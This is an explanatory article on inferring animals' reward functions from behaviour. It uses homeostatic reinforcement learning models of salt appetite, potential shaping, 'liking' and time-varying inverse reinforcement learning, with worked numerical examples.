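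The theory also avoids a circular argument. Keramati and Gutkin note that behaviourists may define reward as whatever animals seek, which makes the claim that animals seek reward empty. In this theory, reward depends on a physical quantity, such as the sodium in a rat's blood, which an experimenter can measure without looking at the rat's choices. But the experimenter can't measure the drive this way and has to assume a formula for it.

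### The assumed shape does the extrapolating

An observer of well-fed rats has data only for $H \ge 0$. Suppose that the drive is $H^2$ in this range but zero whenever sodium is below the ideal level. Every sip that a rat takes at or above the ideal level is worth the same as before, but a sip is now worth 0 − 0 = 0 to a rat at −3. That rat has no reason to seek salt, and it won't drink if drinking takes any effort. The same data would also fit a drive that rises only a tenth as steeply below the ideal level as above it.

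| Sodium level before the sip | Drive $H^2$ everywhere | No drive below 0 | Drive $H^2/10$ below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Keramati and Gutkin use a drive that is symmetric about the setpoint. With their formula, an observer of well-fed rats could have predicted that depleted rats would seek salt, but the prediction would have come from the assumed symmetry rather than from the data. There is good biological reason to expect some drive on both sides, since too little sodium is dangerous as well as too much, but this doesn't imply that the two sides have the same shape. Keramati and Gutkin describe their formula as restrictive and suggest that more general ones might explain behaviour that theirs does not.

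An observer can learn something about the drive from small fluctuations in a healthy rat's sodium. If the drive is $H^2$, a rat 0.5 below its ideal sodium level gains $K - K^2$ from a sip that adds $K$, so it should accept weak salt solutions and refuse those that add more than 1 per sip. Real mice with enough sodium prefer weak salt water to strong, and Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, reproduced this preference with a simulated homeostatic agent. But these observations test only the part of the drive curve near the ideal level.

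#### More than one need

The same difficulty arises with combinations of needs. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $h_i$ is the level of the $i$-th quantity, $h_i^*$ is its ideal level, and $m$ and $n$ determine the shape. Suppose a rat is short of two units of sodium and has enough water. With $n$ = 2 and $m$ = 1, a sip that adds one unit of sodium is worth 4 − 1 = 3. It is also worth 3 with $n$ = 4 and $m$ = 2, since the square root of a fourth power is a square.

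If the rat is also short of three units of water, the sip is still worth 3 under the first formula, but only $\sqrt{97} - \sqrt{82} = 0.79$ under the second. An observer who had studied sodium depletion and thirst separately could not tell which prediction was right. Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with $n > m > 1$ partly because experiments show that one need can suppress another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

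#### Healthy animals avoid the informative states

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated agents that could raise or lower their internal state by one unit at a time and began with no idea which states were dangerous. One agent started 30 units from the setpoint and never went more than 40 units away in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents observed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Each step away from the setpoint increased the drive and so acted as a punishment, which usually turned an agent back long before it reached an extreme state.

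This is good for the agents, but an observer would learn nothing from them about the drive at a deviation of 70. The better an animal regulates its body, the less its ordinary behaviour reveals about severe needs, so experimenters have to create those needs, as they did with drugs in the salt experiment.

### Relief from a need, or dislike of the need itself?

Even if an observer sees every bodily state, part of the reward remains ambiguous. Adding up the discounted reductions in drive and collecting the terms gives

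$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\big] = D(H_0) - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1}).$$

The animal can't change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$, so it earns the most reward by keeping its later drives as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin consider this a central result because it shows that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective.

An animal rewarded for relief also makes the same choices as one penalised by $(1 - \gamma)D$ for its condition after each step, because the two rewards differ by a potential shaping with potential $-D$. Suppose a rat at −3 can take one sip and then stay at −2, or stay at −3 for ever, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the rat is rewarded for relief, it earns 5 for the sip and 0 for doing nothing. If it is penalised for its condition, its total is −4 with the sip and −9 without it. The difference is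 5 either way, so the rat's choices don't show whether it enjoys relief or dislikes being in need.

Changing the discount factor can distinguish the two motives. At 0.5, a rat rewarded for relief behaves as though it loses 0.5 per step for each unit of drive, whereas the rat with the original penalty still loses only 0.1. The rat rewarded for relief will therefore work harder for salt. Without discounting, the total relief depends only on where the animal starts and ends, so an animal rewarded for relief has no reason to correct a deficit sooner rather than later. This is how Keramati and Gutkin explain why animals need to discount the future.

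### Which internal state matters?

The observer has to include the right bodily quantity in the state, and the amount of sodium in the body may not be enough. Uchida and colleagues modelled an experiment with three groups of sodium-depleted mice. One group received salt water directly into the stomach before a drinking test, another experienced a strong salty taste during the test, and a control group received neither. The mice with salt in their stomachs drank about as much as the control group, but the mice with the strong salty taste drank less.

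Uchida and colleagues explain this by assuming, as Keramati and Gutkin do, that an animal uses taste to predict how an outcome will change its body. It calculates the reward from this predicted change, $\hat{K}$, because digestion is too slow to guide each sip. In their simulation, a mouse that was constantly tasting salt expected its sodium to rise whatever it did, so it had less reason to drink. A mouse with salt in its stomach started halfway to its ideal sodium level but learned to drink almost as readily as the control group. An observer therefore can't infer that two mice had the same need because they drank similar amounts.

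Taste also complicates the explanation of overeating. Suppose very tasty food earns a bonus $T$ on top of the reward for reducing drive, and a portion raises the internal state by $K$. With a squared drive, Keramati and Gutkin show that the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/(2K)$, or as making the animal underestimate its internal state by that amount. If a portion adds 1 and the bonus is 4, an animal at its ideal level gains −1 + 4 = 3 from eating. Without the bonus, it would also gain 3 if its setpoint were two units higher, or if it wrongly believed it was two units short.

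An observer can identify the taste bonus by changing the food's nutritional content. If a portion adds 2, an animal with a taste bonus of 4 gains −4 + 4 = 0 at its ideal level, while an animal with a higher setpoint gains 4 − 0 = 4. However, an animal that misperceives its body also gains 4, so the observer still can't distinguish it from one with a higher setpoint. False beliefs about the environment cause the same problem, because the animal's choices depend on the gap between what it wants and what it believes it has.

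### Approach that earns nothing

In the salt experiment, the liquid arrived whatever a rat did to the lever. An observer who assumed that rats choose actions for their consequences would therefore have to assign some reward to touching the lever itself. If a depleted rat touched it on 90 percent of presentations, the observer would conclude, at a temperature of 1, that touching the lever is worth 2.2 more to a depleted rat than leaving it alone.

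This interpretation is even less plausible when approaching makes the animal lose food. In *negative automaintenance*, a lighted key signals that grain is coming, but the bird gets no grain if it pecks the key. Pigeons often peck it anyway. Suppose the grain is worth 4 to a pigeon that pecks on half of the trials. A model of purposeful choice can explain this only if pecking is also worth 4. The model would then predict that if the experimenter stopped delivering grain, the pigeon would peck on 98 percent of trials, since it would no longer lose grain by pecking.

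A better explanation is that cues for valuable outcomes trigger approach automatically. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) describes Pavlovian predictions as producing actions such as approach and licking whether or not those actions help obtain the outcome. A pigeon that pecks for this reason should gradually stop when the light no longer predicts grain.

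An observer can include automatic approach in the planner as a tendency to move towards whatever predicts something valuable. The observer can then infer from the rats' behaviour that salt became valuable to them, not that they valued touching a lever. But this requires an assumption about how strongly an animal is drawn to a cue that predicts a given value. For actions that do have consequences, the observer also has to decide how much of the behaviour is automatic rather than purposeful.

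### Choices that lag behind value

An observer can infer a reward that does not exist when approach is automatic, and can miss a real one when animals need incentive learning. Rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty did not press a lever more for it when they first became thirsty. An observer who assumed the rats chose optimally would infer that the reward for sugar water jumped after they had tasted it while thirsty, although its effect on their bodies had not changed.

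Uchida and colleagues' simulated mice show how this can happen with a fixed reward function. At first, a depleted mouse assigns the same value to drinking salt water and doing nothing, so it chooses at random. It takes about 20 trials before the mouse drinks at almost every opportunity. An observer who saw only the first few trials would think the mouse was indifferent to salt, although each sip already reduced its drive. These mice had to taste salt while depleted before they sought it, so this version of the model does not explain why the rats approached the salt lever immediately.

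In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), van Swieten and Bogacz let the body's condition affect both what an animal learns and how it uses what it has learned. They define the motivation $m$ as the desired level of a resource minus the present level. If $V$ is the animal's estimate of how much salt follows a cue, the cue is worth $mV$ to it. After receiving an amount $r$, the animal changes its estimate in proportion to

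$$m^2 (r - V).$$

They used an $m$ of 0.2 for a rat close to its ideal level and 2 for a depleted rat, so the depleted rat initially learns 100 times as fast. If a rat is trained near its ideal level, $V$ therefore stays close to zero. When the rat later becomes depleted, it responds to the salt but hardly at all to the cue.

The model fits dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues, who trained rats with normal sodium levels and tested them when they were sodium-depleted. Dopamine rose when the salt arrived, but not when the cue appeared. This seems to conflict with the salt-lever experiment, but the same equations can produce an immediate response to the cue. If salt is strongly aversive during training, $m$ is well below zero and $m^2$ is large, so the animal learns quickly how much salt to expect. When depletion then makes $m$ positive, the cue is immediately attractive.

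Whether this explains the difference between the two experiments depends on how far the rats were from their ideal levels during training, which the model doesn't determine. The model does show that an animal may respond weakly to a cue only because it learned little about the cue, not because the outcome has little value.

### "Liking" as a first estimate

An animal has to wait for digestion to find out how nutritious a food is, but it needs some way to judge in the meantime whether eating it was a good choice. Dayan proposes that "liking" provides an early estimate of the food's long-run worth, which the body's later signals can correct.

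In his model, "liking" is a potential $\phi$ that changes the prediction error used for learning:

$$\delta_t = r_t + [\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)] + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

There is no discounting, so this is potential shaping with γ = 1. When an animal tastes something sweet, the potential rises and the animal immediately learns that its last action was good. When digestion is complete, the potential falls. If the food was as nutritious as it tasted, its nutritional reward cancels this fall. If it was less nutritious, the animal experiences a negative prediction error and gradually lowers its estimate.

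Dayan simulated three flavours. One was not sweet but had a nutritional value of 2, one tasted as if it had a nutritional value of 2 but had none, and one tasted as if it had a nutritional value of 1 and did. The sweet flavour with no nutritional value quickly became attractive, but its learned value eventually fell to zero. The flavour that was not sweet became attractive slowly and ended with the highest value. Dayan knew of no animal experiment that had made this comparison, so these results are predictions.

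If Dayan is right, an observer cannot infer what an optimal animal "likes" from its choices. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so an animal that loves sweetness and one that is indifferent to it will make the same choices once they have learned what each food is worth. This holds even if "liking" depends on the body's condition, as it does for salt, because the potential can depend on any part of the state.

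An observer could learn about "liking" from choices made during learning. In Dayan's simulation, the sweet flavour is at first more attractive than the nutritious one, and the order later reverses. But to infer the potential from this change, the observer has to know how the animal learns. Facial reactions measure "liking" more directly. They can't show what the animal will eventually choose, which is to be expected if "liking" is only a first estimate.

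Dayan also considers extending this idea to all rewards. Evolution might have given animals a potential that estimates something like their expected lifetime, so that food is rewarding only because it raises the estimate. If there were no other reward, the changes over a whole life would add up to the final potential minus the initial one. Without discounting, actions would differ in total reward only if they led to different final potentials. As with Keramati and Gutkin's drive, the timing of relief would matter only if the animal discounted the changes.

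### Experiments that change the need or the outcome

The most direct way to choose between explanations is to change one part of the situation at a time. An experimenter can do this by comparing a rat's responses to sodium chloride, potassium chloride and lithium chloride. All three are salts, but only sodium chloride replaces lost sodium. Lithium chloride tastes like sodium chloride to a rat because it stimulates the same taste fibres, while potassium chloride tastes different.

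In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Gutkin, Roitman and colleagues modelled a ten-minute test that Fortin and Roitman published in 2018. Sodium-depleted rats could drink from two bottles. Fourteen rats chose between sodium and potassium, and potassium made up only about 10 percent of what they drank. Another fifteen chose between sodium and lithium, and drank similar amounts of each.

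The first result is evidence against a general appetite for salts or for drinking. The second shows that in a short test, depleted rats respond to the taste of sodium, whether or not the solution restores their sodium level. That result doesn't show whether they want the taste for its own sake or use it as a sign that they are about to get sodium. To distinguish these motives, experimenters have to give the rats time to learn that lithium doesn't meet their need.

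Duriez and colleagues simulated such a test. Their agents started with the same estimate for sodium and lithium and corrected it after each drink by comparing the expected and actual changes in sodium. When only lithium was available, the estimate fell almost to zero over 100 trials, and the probability of drinking fell to about 0.2. When both salts were available, the agents couldn't tell them apart by taste, so they learned a value about halfway between the two. They also drank more in total and took longer to reach their ideal sodium level.

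These are predictions about rats, not observations. A real test would also have to account for lithium chloride making rats ill, because animals avoid tastes they associate with sickness. If rats gradually stopped drinking lithium, the reason could be nausea rather than learning that it contains no sodium.

#### How much did the model explain?

Duriez and colleagues chose the model's parameters to reproduce the rats' low preference for potassium, and they assumed that an inexperienced rat values sodium and lithium equally. The model's agreement with the original experiment on these two results therefore shows that homeostatic learning can produce the behaviour, but not that the rats learn this way.

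The researchers used a single number, the preference for potassium, to estimate six quantities: the setpoint, the learning rate, the randomness of choice, the effect of each drink, the rate of sodium loss and the effort of drinking. One number can't determine six unknowns, so the estimates depend heavily on the ranges the researchers considered plausible.

The dopamine data provide a more independent check. In depleted rats, sodium and lithium produced a dopamine response, but potassium did not. The response to sodium was smaller over the last five of ten infusions than over the first five. The model's prediction errors followed the same pattern without further fitting. However, each comparison included only five or six rats, so the lack of a significant difference between model and data is weak support for the model's exact form.

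#### Measuring the drive itself

Duriez and colleagues call measuring the drive function from behaviour a key remaining challenge. In principle, an experimenter could deplete rats to several levels and observe their choices at each. Suppose a rat has the drive $H^2$ and a temperature of 1, and considers only its next sip. The log odds that it drinks are then 5 at a sodium level of −3, 3 at −2 and 1 at −1. Their sum, 9, is the difference in drive between −3 and the ideal level. With enough levels, the experimenter could reconstruct the whole curve over the range tested, apart from a constant.

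A rat with log odds of 5 drinks on more than 99 percent of occasions, and such extreme frequencies are hard to estimate. The experimenter could make drinking more effortful until the rat drank only half the time, and measure the sip's value by the effort required. This assumes that the rat dislikes effort equally in every condition. A depleted rat might tire sooner, which would make salt seem less valuable to it than it is. The randomness of the rat's choices (its temperature) could also change with its condition, and the experimenter might mistake less random choices for a stronger need.

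Keramati and Gutkin suggest a test that distinguishes their theory from simpler ones. In many models, including van Swieten and Bogacz's approximation, an outcome's worth is its size multiplied by the present need, so a larger portion is always better for a deprived animal. With the drive $H^2$, a portion that adds $K$ is worth $6K - K^2$ to a rat at −3. This worth rises to 9 when $K$ is 3, falls to zero when $K$ is 6, and is negative for larger portions because they leave the rat further above its ideal level than it started below it.

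### Letting the reward change over time

Observers who can't measure an animal's internal state can instead model its reward function as changing over time, but this leaves the reward even less constrained. Shehab and colleagues show that a soft-optimal policy observed over $T$ steps is consistent with any choice of value function at each step. With ten places and 40 steps, there are 400 free values instead of ten, so the observer has to restrict how the reward changes.

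Shehab and colleagues assume as few changes in the reward function as possible. They note that some earlier methods assume it drifts gradually and at random, while others require the observer to know how many reward functions the agent switches between. Ashwood and colleagues developed a method that assumes gradual drift, *dynamic inverse reinforcement learning*, and applied it to mice. Behaviour alone doesn't establish either assumption, though gradual drift suits an animal that slowly becomes full, and a few distinct reward functions suit one that alternates between, for example, looking for water and resting.

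A reward that changes with time can describe the same behaviour as one that depends on the body, but it is less useful for prediction. Suppose a rat starts at a sodium level of −3 and takes four sips, worth 5, 3, 1 and −1 to it. An observer who records only the time will conclude that the rat loses interest in salt over the session. If the experimenter starts the next session with the rat at −1, this observer will expect the first sip to be worth 5 again, but it will be worth only 1. An observer who knows the rat's sodium level and has the right drive function can predict this correctly.

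An observer can also compare groups of animals in known conditions, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did in 2018 with fed and starved worms. Worms tend to return to a temperature at which they were fed and to avoid one at which they starved. Fitting a separate reward function to each group requires no assumption about how hunger changes the reward. But the observer has to assume that worms within a group share the same reward, and that starvation doesn't also change how they plan or how randomly they move. The observer also can't predict what a slightly hungry worm will do without assuming how the reward changes between the two conditions.
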